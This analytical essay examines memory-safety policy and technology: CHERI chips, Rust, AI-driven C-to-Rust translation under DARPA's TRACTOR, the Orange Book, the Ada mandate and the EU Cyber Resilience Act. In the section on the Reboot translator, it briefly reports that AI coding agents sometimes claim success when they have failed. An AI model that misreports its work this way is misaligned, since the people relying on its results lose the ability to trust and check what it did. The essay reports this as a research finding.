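The search for customers has since become more organised. In April 2026 PA Consulting and the government launched the CHERI Adoption Collective, which brings together organisations from energy, defence, telecoms and the chip industry, according to Design & Reuse's *EnSilica selected for UK CHERI Adoption Collective* (2026). The Collective is a better use of a small budget than more publicity, because a telecoms company can say exactly what it needs a chip to do before buying one.

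Private demand looks modest so far. SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million in September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5m to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026). Its chief executive described demand as overwhelming, but the company's own figures, given in Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026), are over £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts, nearly four times as much.

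Some of the investment is public too. Managers of the Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II led both this round and an earlier one of £2.5 million, and British Business Bank's *SCI Semiconductor* (2025) lists that fund among the state-owned bank's programmes. Public backing is not improper, and young chip companies often need patient investors, but it makes the money SCI has raised poor evidence that the market wants CHERI. SCI's orders are better evidence of demand, and they are small for a chip company.

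In early 2026, the CHERI Alliance reported that adoption was growing but still consisted mostly of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was advancing quickly but hardware lagged, and most organisations still relied on development boards, prototypes or simulated chips. The Alliance also named limited commercial demand as a barrier. It exists to promote CHERI, so it had an incentive to give a more favourable account.

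### Do new processors simply take decades?

Supporters of CHERI can reply that slow adoption is normal for changes to processors. Arm's first processor ran in 1985, but the big cloud companies began to offer Arm servers only in the late 2010s. Processors with 64-bit addresses appeared in the early 1990s and reached phones in 2013. Even memory tagging, a much smaller change than CHERI, took about six years to go from Arm's published specification to Apple's always-on version. By that standard CHERI, which began in 2010 and had its first fast prototype in 2022, is not especially late. DSIT's 2024 study also found long adoption cycles in telecoms and cars, two of the industries where CHERI has the most to offer.

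This argument is a good reason not to call CHERI a failure yet. It also suggests that the British programme was too short for what it set out to do. One participant told UKRI's evaluators that the programme would ideally have had more time to build up tools and interest before the industrial trials produced results, but the fund behind it had a fixed end date.

But the slow adoption of successful processor changes does not show that CHERI will succeed, because many other processor ideas went nowhere after decades. For example, the earlier capability machines had little influence after the 1990s. The successful changes gave buyers something they wanted, such as longer battery life, lower cost or room for more memory. RISC-V began in the same year as CHERI and is already in many commercial products, largely because it saves chip companies money. CHERI mainly protects against attacks that might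 never have happened, and most buyers cannot see that benefit. Time alone will not give them a reason to choose CHERI, but a purchasing rule that required memory safety might.

A microcontroller runs a small amount of software that one company can control, so using CHERI in more microcontrollers would be weak evidence about whether thousands of app makers would recompile their programs for phones and servers. Of the projects funded in November 2025, the most relevant to phones and servers is therefore lowRISC's, which aims to prepare a CHERI processor core powerful enough to run Linux for commercial use.

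## Did government advice move programmers to memory-safe languages?

Government advice did not start the move to memory-safe languages. Google and Microsoft were already turning to Rust when the NSA recommended such languages in November 2022, and officials took much of their evidence from those two companies. The advice may have persuaded slower companies to follow, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did. The American government has a more distinctive role in a newer effort to use AI to translate old C programs into Rust.

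### How Rust prevents memory errors

Rust gives every piece of data a single owner, usually a variable, and frees the memory when the program has finished with that owner. If the program hands the data to a new owner, it can no longer use the data through the old one. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through references. The compiler ensures that no reference outlives the data and that, while one part of the program can change the data, no other part holds a reference to it.

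These rules prevent use-after-free errors:

```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("Maria")];  // a list with one name
let first = &names[0];                        // borrows that name
names.clear();                                // error: frees a borrowed name
println!("{}", first);                        // still needs the name
```

The third line would empty the list and free the memory that holds "Maria", but the fourth line still uses that memory, so the compiler rejects the program. A C compiler would normally accept the equivalent code, and the last line would print whatever the memory held by then.

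Rust prevents overflows with bounds checks. It tracks the length n of every array, and a program may use position i only if 0 ≤ i < n. The compiler often can't determine i in advance, because i may depend on a message from the network. In that case, the program checks i as it runs and stops if it is out of range, so the twelve-byte copy into an eight-byte array would crash the program.

Java and Go also prevent these errors, but they rely on a garbage collector, which looks for unused memory while the program runs and can cause delays. Rust makes most of its checks before the program runs. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that this makes Rust's timing predictable enough for systems that must respond within a fixed time. Rust can also call C code directly, so a company can replace an old program piece by piece.

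### What "unsafe" blocks leave open

Some necessary operations break Rust's rules. A driver may have to write to a fixed hardware address, and the compiler can't check what happens inside a C library. Rust allows such operations only in code marked `unsafe`. That code can follow a raw pointer, which has no bounds check and no guarantee that the data still exists. Most of Rust's other checks still apply, and the marking shows reviewers which lines need the closest attention.

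About 4% of the Rust code in Android is in unsafe blocks, according to Vander Stoep. In 2025 Google's engineers found a buffer overflow in unsafe code in a library that reads images, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages.

That was the first potential memory vulnerability in roughly five million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because one flaw is a very small sample and people have had many more years to search the older code. But even if people eventually found 50 such flaws in the same Rust code, the rate would be about a hundredth of that for C and C++.

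Rust also does not prevent other kinds of flaw, and a Rust program can still crash. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to Rust code that tried to retrieve a missing value.

### The official advice, 2022 to 2025

In November 2022, the NSA issued guidance recommending memory-safe languages in general. According to TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, the agency's list includes Python, Java, C#, Go, Swift and Rust. Most programmers who built websites or business applications already used one of these. The advice therefore mattered mainly for operating systems, network equipment and other software where C and C++ were still normal.

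In December 2023, CISA and seven partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked software makers to publish "memory safety roadmaps", which are plans for removing memory errors from their products (CISA, 2023). The subtitle of their guide addresses senior executives as well as technical experts, because only executives can approve years of rewriting code. In February 2024, a White House report, *Back to the Building Blocks*, also encouraged a move to memory-safe languages.

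CISA and the FBI added a deadline in October 2024. The first version of their guide, on the IC3 website, called it dangerous for makers of existing C or C++ products to have no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. They revised the guide after 78 public comments. The second version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), also calls it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in a language like C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative is readily available. It exempts products from the roadmap if their makers have announced that support will end before 2030.

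Companies had only to publish a plan by 2026, although TechRepublic's headline suggests they had to stop using C by then. A company could publish a plan without changing any code. The guide is also voluntary, unlike the Pentagon's earlier mandate to use the language Ada. In June 2025, CISA and the NSA followed it with more practical advice on the difficulties of changing languages.

### What happened after the deadline

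Nobody appears to have counted how many companies published a roadmap by the deadline. This is surprising, because the roadmaps are public and searching for those of the hundred largest suppliers would take little work. Without a count, CISA cannot show that the deadline worked.

Supporters usually cite the number of companies that signed a pledge under Secure by Design, the campaign CISA started in April 2023, but that number doesn't measure moves to memory-safe languages. More than 250 technology companies signed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The pledge has seven parts, including default passwords, security patches and the reduction of whole classes of vulnerability. CISA and the FBI connect that last part to memory errors, but also to two kinds of injection attack. A company could presumably meet that part of the pledge by working on injection without changing its C code.

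The campaign then lost its three senior advisers. One left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025. CISA said its approach would "evolve". The agency has kept making the argument, most recently in a review that Help Net Security covered in September 2026, but it has fewer people to press companies on it. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In November 2026, Lord and Zabierek started their own organisation to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

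### Android's falling numbers

Android is the best evidence that changing languages reduces memory errors in a real product. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. By 2024 the number was below 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Memory errors fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The counts are more informative than the percentages, because a percentage also falls when people find more flaws of other kinds.

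Rust can't explain the whole decline. Vander Stoep's figures show that Google's engineers added far more C++ than Rust to Android up to 2022, and by then the yearly count had already fallen by more than 60%. Android also uses Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google was working hard to find and fix old flaws. Rust probably matters more in later years. In the first three quarters of 2025, the engineers added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

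The switch to Rust seems to have made the engineers faster, too. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Google chose which projects to write in Rust, so differences between projects may explain some of the gap. But many of the same engineers work in both languages, which makes it less likely that Rust simply attracted better programmers.

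### Why new code matters most

A company can reduce memory errors quickly without rewriting its old code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in code that stays in use, so recent code tends to contain a disproportionate share of the remaining flaws. If a company writes its new code in Rust, it stops adding memory errors while its programmers continue to fix the old ones.

A simple model shows how fast this could work. Let F(0) be the number of memory errors that people report in the first year, and suppose that the number halves every h years once nobody adds new ones. After t years it is

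F(t) = F(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Android's yearly count of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 to just under 50 in five years, which corresponds to a half-life, h, of about 2.3 years. At that rate the count would drop by about 95% in a decade. The model is crude because Google has continued to add some C++ and the count includes only flaws that people find and report. AI tools may also find many old flaws that human reviewers missed, which would raise the count for a while and make old code a more urgent problem.

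CISA and the FBI recommend much the same order in their guide, which suggests that a company might write new components in a memory-safe language first and later rewrite the riskiest old ones, such as those that handle encryption. Google has done both. It replaced Chromium's C++ code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, because that code handles files from untrusted sources.

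Operating system kernels have changed more slowly. Linux accepted its first Rust code in late 2022, after years of preparation by volunteers and companies. Android's first kernel with Rust enabled, based on Linux 6.12, includes Google's first production Rust driver. Microsoft began putting Rust into small parts of the Windows kernel in 2023. The Linux and Windows kernels are still overwhelmingly older C or C++ code, so their memory errors will take much longer to disappear than those in the newer parts of Android.

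### Did the advice cause any of this?

Google allowed Rust in Android's system code in 2021, more than a year before the NSA's guidance. Its engineers said they did so because memory errors still made up about 70% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities, despite all their efforts to detect and contain them, according to TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*. Official guidance later cited Android's experience as evidence. So at the companies that moved first, influence ran mainly from industry to government.

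A sceptic could argue that large companies shaped the guidance to suit themselves. It recommended what Google and Microsoft were already doing, so it cost them little, while a smaller rival with a lot of old C code faced high costs. Companies also weakened parts of the campaign. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA first wanted firmer commitments in the pledge, but executives resisted.

Large firms supplied the evidence and softened the demands, but the industry's complaints suggest that they did not control the campaign. In March 2025 BSA, a major software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity". Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reports that some saw the guide as a first step towards making companies legally liable for flaws. Companies would hardly have worried so much about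 advice they had written for their own benefit.

Supporters of the advice make a more modest claim, that it influenced boards of directors and companies that had fallen behind. This is plausible, because an engineer who wants two years to rewrite a network component has a better chance if the FBI has called the current one dangerous, and a hospital can ask a supplier for its memory-safety roadmap. Lord said that the campaign had "created real momentum", but he had led it. A fair test would check whether suppliers of critical infrastructure reduced the amount of new C code they wrote after the guidance by more than similar companies that it did not address. No such comparison seems to exist. The advice probably had some effect on slower companies, but there's no good reason to think the effect was large.

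### DARPA's attempt to translate old C

Advice also did nothing to reduce the cost of rewriting code. Wallach, who manages DARPA's Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) programme, quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. At that price almost no company will rewrite code that works. TRACTOR is meant to make rewriting cheap enough by automating it. One reason DARPA (2024) gave for the programme is that the Pentagon keeps its systems for a long time and depends on C more than most organisations do.

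Wallach proposed the idea in December 2022, DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. According to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025), one of the teams, a group of four universities, received $5 million. Language models improved greatly in the two and a half years before work began, and Wallach asks in his slides whether the programme is still needed. He answers that writing the Rust is only part of the job. Someone also has to convince engineers to abandon their old C code, and they need evidence that the new program does the same thing.

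Earlier automatic translators produced poor Rust. C2Rust, the best known, follows fixed rules and copies C's pointers directly into unsafe blocks, so it copies the memory errors too. In a test by Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2026), an average of about 70% of the lines were unsafe in the 15 programs that C2Rust translated successfully. Language models can reorganise a program to fit Rust's ownership rules, as a human programmer would.

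MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the six teams' translators for DARPA, and Okhravi and colleagues, who work there, describe the process. The teams receive some of the C programs six months in advance, and the laboratory keeps others secret. A translation counts as correct if it produces the same output as the C program on every test. The laboratory also measures speed, readability and the number of operations that really need an unsafe block. Those operations are hard to count. One team produced a safe function with an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

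On the first set of 150 small programs, the average team translated 82.2% correctly, the best 98.7% and the worst 48.0%, according to figures that Farrukh and colleagues quote. The second set has 80 projects of up to 3,000 lines, chosen for difficult uses of memory. Intel, which takes part in TRACTOR, tested its own tool on this set with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tool translated 73 of the 80 projects completely correctly at the first attempt, and 75 when it could use test results to correct its mistakes (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*).

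### Six interpreters and their hidden tests

Reboot, a system from the National University of Singapore and Amazon, has translated six larger programs. All are interpreters, which run code written in another language and often supplied by strangers. AI systems tend to do badly when given a whole program at once, so Reboot first removes features from the C version one by one. The JavaScript interpreter, for example, is reduced until it can do little more than print a word. Reboot translates this version into Rust and then restores the features in turn, testing the program at each step. Some AI agents write the code and others check it, because the agents writing it sometimes report success when they have failed.

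Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, wrote a second set of tests for each program and kept it hidden from Reboot:

| Interpreter | Language it runs | Lines of C | Hidden tests passed | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | Awk, for processing text | 6,332 | 78.8% | $714 |
| gnu-bc | A calculator language | 7,525 | 78.6% | $463 |
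| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 91.8% | $950 |
| picoc | Part of C | 8,486 | 69.5% | $971 |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 74.8% | $958 |
| pocketpy | Part of Python | 23,271 | 61.6% | $1,782 |

All six translations passed every test that Reboot could see, but there were failures on the hidden tests. Code from any translator that reports only the tests it worked with may have similar hidden failures. An interpreter that gets a quarter of unfamiliar cases wrong can't replace the original.

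Reboot still cost only 6 to 11 cents a line, about a ten-thousandth of the industry estimate, and each program needed at most 11 decisions from a person, each taking about five minutes. The two costs aren't really comparable, because a company would also have to fix the failures and satisfy itself that none remained. But Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and newer models should do better.

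The translations did improve security. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, and the memory errors among them, such as buffer overflows and use-after-frees, were gone from the Rust version. Most of the translated programs had median slowdowns of 28 to 51%. That would be a serious drawback in a data centre, but Rust can generally match C for speed, so the translations probably cause much of the slowdown, and engineers could reduce it.

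### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Other translators have a worse problem than Reboot, because their own checks accepted incorrect programs. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) took the published output of eleven AI translators and ran each Rust program and its C original on the same new inputs. All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations.

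In nearly all of those 86 cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. For example, one C function adds a chosen number of characters from a text to a buffer, but its translation ignored the number and added the whole text. None of the 14 tests the translator ran on that library called the function. Another system used a formal verification tool that never reached the statement it was supposed to check, and reported success without comparing anything.

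DARPA's hidden tests have the same weakness. A system called ACTOR translated the TRACTOR programs, and Hassnain found defects in 36 of the 149 translations he tested. ACTOR had counted 26 of those 36 as correct because they passed DARPA's tests. Many of the defects were minor. For instance, the C version of a program might accept a number with a space in front of it, while the Rust version rejected it. But an old factory system may depend on that kind of detail.

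Hassnain probably undercounted, because his tests missed many of the bugs he planted to check them. But several of the translators date from 2024 or 2025, so his results are better evidence of how researchers check translations than of what the best AI can do now.

In a more encouraging case, Arvinte and Cornelius translated a command-line tool based on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, without using its tests. The resulting 116,000 or so lines of Rust contained no unsafe code and compiled, but some commands crashed immediately. Using another AI model, a programmer spent about eight hours and $6.50 in AI costs repairing the program until it could run the project's standard benchmark. One command that had crashed now gave exactly the right output on a large collection of files. This suggests that repairing a flawed translation can be far cheaper than rewriting a program by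 hand, though it doesn't show that the whole program was correct.

AI can also write the missing tests. Intel gave Claude Mythos Preview 68 C libraries, and the model wrote tests that, on average, exercised 88% of the branches in a library's code and cost about $13 per library. These tests worked as well during translation as tests written by experts. They may be most useful if they are withheld during translation and then used to check the finished code, since the hidden tests exposed Reboot's mistakes.

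### What TRACTOR adds

TRACTOR probably did more to make AI translation measurable than to cause it. Hassnain found 34 AI systems for translating C to Rust with published success rates, and companies such as Amazon have their own reasons to fund the work. But most research groups test their translators on programs they chose themselves, and few would pay an independent laboratory to build a common set, as TRACTOR did. Outside researchers such as Farrukh and colleagues already use the TRACTOR programs to compare their systems with those of DARPA's teams. The common set is a good use of public money, although its hidden tests need to become stricter.

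The published results still come from test programs and demonstrations, so TRACTOR has not yet changed the software people use. If translation becomes reliable, companies will have to decide what to translate first. Android's experience suggests that much old code can wait, and every translation risks adding new mistakes to a program that people have debugged for decades. Wallach would start with parsers, which read input from outside the program. They are often small enough to test thoroughly, and he says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of the reported vulnerabilities in C and C++.

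## Have purchasing rules and laws worked better than advice?

Purchasing rules have sometimes worked better than advice, mainly when suppliers could comply by adding a little to products they already sold to everyone. Two older American rules that required more, the top security ratings of the 1980s and the mandate to write military software in Ada, did not change the wider market. A newer American requirement for software suppliers lasted less than two years in its standard form. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is stronger than any of these, but most of it does not apply until December 2027.

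### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the American military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer that held data at different secrecy levels. No commercial operating system could do this safely. The government first paid contractors to build special systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to rate commercial products, so that government buyers could ask for a rating. The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, published the criteria in 1983 in a book with an orange cover.

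Each class in the Orange Book includes the requirements of the classes below it. The last column totals the evaluations that *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists by year. Some products appear several times because their makers had new versions rated.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
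| C2 | The system records who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry secrecy labels, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | Labels cover the whole system, and its makers look for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A separate security core, which its makers can analyse | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof that the design obeys the security policy | 4 |

Systems in the B classes use labels to enforce two rules. Let L(u) be the clearance of the user who runs a program and L(f) the label of a file. The program may read the file only if L(u) ≥ L(f), and may write to it only if L(f) ≥ L(u). The second rule protects against malicious software. Without it, a game run by a general could copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one.

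Even class A1 demanded less proof than the seL4 kernel later had. The makers of an A1 system had to prove that its design obeyed the policy, but not that its code followed the design. The drafts included a higher class, A2, that required proof of the code. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that he and the other writers removed it because no practical product could have met it.

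They also argued about whether to have a single scale. Some wanted buyers to choose individual requirements from a menu. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, replied that purchasing officers know how to specify a purchase but can't judge competing technical designs, so they need a simple ranking from worst to best. This was a good argument, and Shull's five levels for the Pentagon follow similar reasoning. But a single scale meant that a very simple device could not earn a high rating for reliability unless it also had all the security functions required for that rating.

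### Slow evaluations

The suppliers had discussed the drafts with the government for years and thought they knew what the classes meant. One draft had named RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access to files, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 the evaluators rated RACF only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file was free of data from deleted ones.

Many disputes followed. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for the lower classes, for which the Orange Book required very little documentation. Suppliers hired people to write these documents, which according to Lipner served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the programmers.

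The Center was also slow. The National Academies' 1991 chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that it was completing about five evaluations a year in 1990. Many of its evaluators had little experience of complex systems, and one staff member told the study's committee, "We don't speed things up." A product typically took three to six years to develop and release. Evaluations tended to come late in that period, so a rating often arrived after the supplier had replaced the product. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after seven years of work, including five years of evaluation.

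### Why Digital Equipment cancelled its secure kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, started planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. The kernel would run several operating systems on one machine and keep their data apart, much as seL4 later did on the HACMS helicopter. A prototype worked by 1984, but full tests at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well and the engineers expected an A1 rating, but the company cancelled the product in 1990.

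Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never repay the remaining cost. By then the VAX model the engineers had built the kernel for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The kernel did not support Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems, but the fixes would have cost more.

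Export controls further reduced the market. A supplier needed government approval for each foreign sale of a B3 or A1 system, even to a NATO ally. The National Academies found that officials had approved every application over three years, about 15 a year. But a customer may not wait for a licence, and the figure excludes products that companies never built because they feared the controls.

Some of Digital's engineers thought there were enough buyers, which can't be disproved because the kernel never went on sale. But other companies' results support Lipner. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system with an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that the market would be at most 5% larger with an A1 rating than with a B3 rating, so the company dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating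 system and gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it.

### Why agencies bought unrated products

The government had encouraged companies to build secure systems, but its own agencies often didn't require them. Agencies needed computers that ran their existing programs, and few such computers had a security rating. The National Academies' committee examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989. Five contained no security requirements, and thirteen cited official standards, but three military requests among those thirteen did not specify an Orange Book class.

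Buyers also gave up requirements that nobody could meet. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from a purchase of personal computers because no suitable machine had the rating. Suppliers sometimes objected that strict requirements limited competition, which purchasing officers are supposed to encourage. Before the Center had finished its criteria for databases, the Air Force adopted a Sybase database that was meant to reach B1. Each decision was reasonable, but together they showed suppliers that they could sell without a rating.

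Many users also disliked what the higher classes offered. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system based on the label rules almost unusable. An officer who has a Secret message open can't send an unclassified reply, because the second rule forbids it. Designers exempted certain trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee. Private companies had even less use for labels. Banks, for instance, worried more about someone altering their records than reading them.

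### The rule that suppliers followed

In 1987 the government issued a more modest rule, with the slogan "C2 by '92". It required agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive data. The rule drew a large response, but it came after the deadline. The Center had completed 30 evaluations of all classes by the end of 1992, and it completed 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone.

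Agencies complied because a supplier could add the C2 features to its standard operating system and sell the same product to everyone. Once most suppliers had done so, an agency could hardly buy a commercial system without a rating, even if it made no effort to comply.

It is less clear whether the rule made computers safer. Individual logins, access controls and security logs are normal today, but Lipner leaves open whether suppliers would have added them without it. A rating could also apply to a computer that few people would want. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating covered only machines with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

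When independent researchers began attacking commercial products in the late 1990s, rated products did no better than others. A C2 rating mainly certified that a product had security features, which a memory error can bypass. In 2014 the American successor to the Center's scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers into label systems that hardly anyone used. He reviewed the drafts and later ran the VAX project, so he knows the history well. But his own team took eight years to bring its product to field tests, which gives him some reason to blame the market instead, so the sales of SCOMP are better evidence than his judgement.

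### The Ada mandate

The Pentagon created Ada in the 1970s as a standard programming language for its weapons and other critical systems. Unless the programmer turns the checks off, Ada checks array bounds while a program runs, so the twelve-byte copy would cause an error instead of overwriting the next variable. Ada does not prevent every use-after-free error, because programmers can release memory by hand. The Pentagon mainly wanted software that was more reliable and easier to maintain, and security was only part of that aim.

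According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the Pentagon required Ada for new software from 1987. Congress passed a law in 1990, effective June 1991, requiring Ada where it was cost-effective. Developers who wanted another language needed a waiver, but many did not request one. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that Emmett Paige, the official in charge, had always supported the mandate, but that nobody at the Pentagon, including him, had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver.

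The best-known evidence on Ada's quality and cost is favourable but comes from one company. In 1995 Stephen Zeigler of Rational Software compared the parts of his company's programming tools written in C with those written in Ada. The Ada code had cost about half as much to develop, and customers had found almost 90% fewer bugs in it. Rational sold Ada tools, and its programmers were experts in the language, so an ordinary contractor might have gained much less. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think the mandate failed because Ada was a bad language.

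The National Research Council had studied the policy at Paige's request. It advised the Pentagon to keep the mandate for warfighting software, let other projects choose their language, and spend $15 million a year on keeping Ada up to date. Keller reports that Paige urged the Pentagon's leaders to follow this advice. But in April 1997, Paige ended the mandate completely and let each project's engineers choose the language.

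Ada struggled because the Pentagon, though a huge buyer of weapons software, was a shrinking part of the overall software market. A compiler costs roughly the same to write whether a thousand people use it or a million, so tools for C and C++ became cheaper and better as commercial use grew. Students learned the languages that most employers wanted, which made Ada programmers harder to find. An extra $15 million a year could have maintained Ada, but not matched the software industry's spending on other languages.

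Requiring Ada may also have made it less popular. A vice president at Rational told Keller that many engineers were hostile to the language because the Pentagon had imposed it, and that a looser policy might help it. He welcomed the end of the mandate even though he sold Ada tools, which suggests he believed this.

A rule that favoured memory-safe languages today would avoid much of this problem, because Google, Microsoft and others already pay for Rust's tools and train programmers to use it. With Ada, the government had to support most of the market itself.

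### Supplier attestation, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from suppliers who developed it securely. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, made this a requirement in September 2022. Suppliers had to attest, or formally declare, that they followed certain practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the approval of the standard attestation form to March 2024.

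The practices concerned how a company worked. For example, it had to protect the computers on which it built its software and check its code for vulnerabilities. The form did not require memory safety or formal verification, so a company that wrote all its new code in C could sign it truthfully. Suppliers also did not have to produce a document describing their process, according to *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* by Lipner, who now directs SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development.

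OMB cancelled the requirement in a memorandum on 23 January 2026. It called the system "unproven and burdensome" and said the system put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what to ask for. Many companies expected the change because, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes, the administration had already dropped a plan to write attestation into the federal purchasing regulations.

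It was fair to call the form "unproven", since nobody appears to have shown that suppliers who signed it had fewer flaws in their software than those who didn't. The claim that it was "burdensome" is less convincing. Lipner writes that SAFECode did not find it especially so, because any company with a mature security programme would already meet its requirements. A small supplier without one may have found it harder. If every agency now writes its own form, suppliers will have more paperwork than before.

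The change also divides the government's buying power. A supplier that would not risk losing the whole federal market may be willing to lose one agency's business. But an agency can now ask for something more demanding than the old form. OMB also complained that the old policy ignored insecure hardware, which gives an agency some support if it wants to request chips like CHERI.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

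The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the European Union that can connect to another device or a network. It protects private customers as well as public ones, so a supplier can't avoid it by giving up government contracts. It took effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
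| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the security requirements for products |

A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* says a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to national response teams and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) points out that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily, and that the duty to report may put more pressure on them to fix flaws.

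From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bar manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must also ship secure default settings, list each product's main software components, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require memory safety or formal verification. Manufacturers must limit the ways an attacker can get into a product and use appropriate techniques to reduce the damage from an attack, but they could do that with C code and the partial defences in ordinary compilers. But the Act does regulate the product as well as the process. A supplier could truthfully sign the American form and still sell a product with a known flaw that it had failed to fix, whereas the Act will require it to fix any known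 exploitable flaw before selling the product. This ban will become stricter in practice as AI tools find more flaws, although it doesn't cover flaws that nobody has discovered.

Technical standards will settle many of the details, because the law presumes that a product complies if its maker follows an official standard. June Andronick got three additions about formal verification into the draft standard for secure operating systems. That standard could therefore matter more to the makers of verified kernels than the text of the Act.

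Most manufacturers can assess their own products, which avoids the long queues of the Orange Book but leaves regulators to catch false claims later. If the authorities in 27 countries have too few inspectors, compliance could become as uneven as it was with Ada. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that the Act also mostly exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them, though the duty to report still covers them. The reporting rules are less than three months old, so there is no evidence yet that they have reduced harm.

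### What makes compliance worthwhile

A rough calculation explains why companies followed some of these rules and neglected others. Let V be a supplier's yearly profit from the buyers a rule covers, and e the share of that profit it would lose by ignoring the rule. Let L be the number of years the product will sell, T the number of those years that pass before it gets approval, and C the cost of complying. Complying pays if

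e × V × (L − T) > C

Suppose the profit is $10 million a year and the product will sell for six years. With strict enforcement (e = 0.9) and approval within a year, complying is worth up to $45 million. If most buyers ignore the rule (e = 0.2) and approval takes four years, complying is worth only $4 million, even though the government buys just as much. These numbers are invented, but slow evaluation and weak enforcement did reduce the value of an Orange Book rating in this way.

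The calculation also shows why a large budget is not enough. The Pentagon mattered greatly to defence contractors, but it failed to police waivers, which kept e low for Ada. A1 systems had a small V and a very large C. C2 had the same government as its customer and succeeded because C was low. The voluntary guidance on memory-safe languages had no penalty, so e depended entirely on whether customers asked about it. The Cyber Resilience Act has by far the largest V, and T is close to zero for products that manufacturers assess themselves, so the main uncertainty is enforcement.

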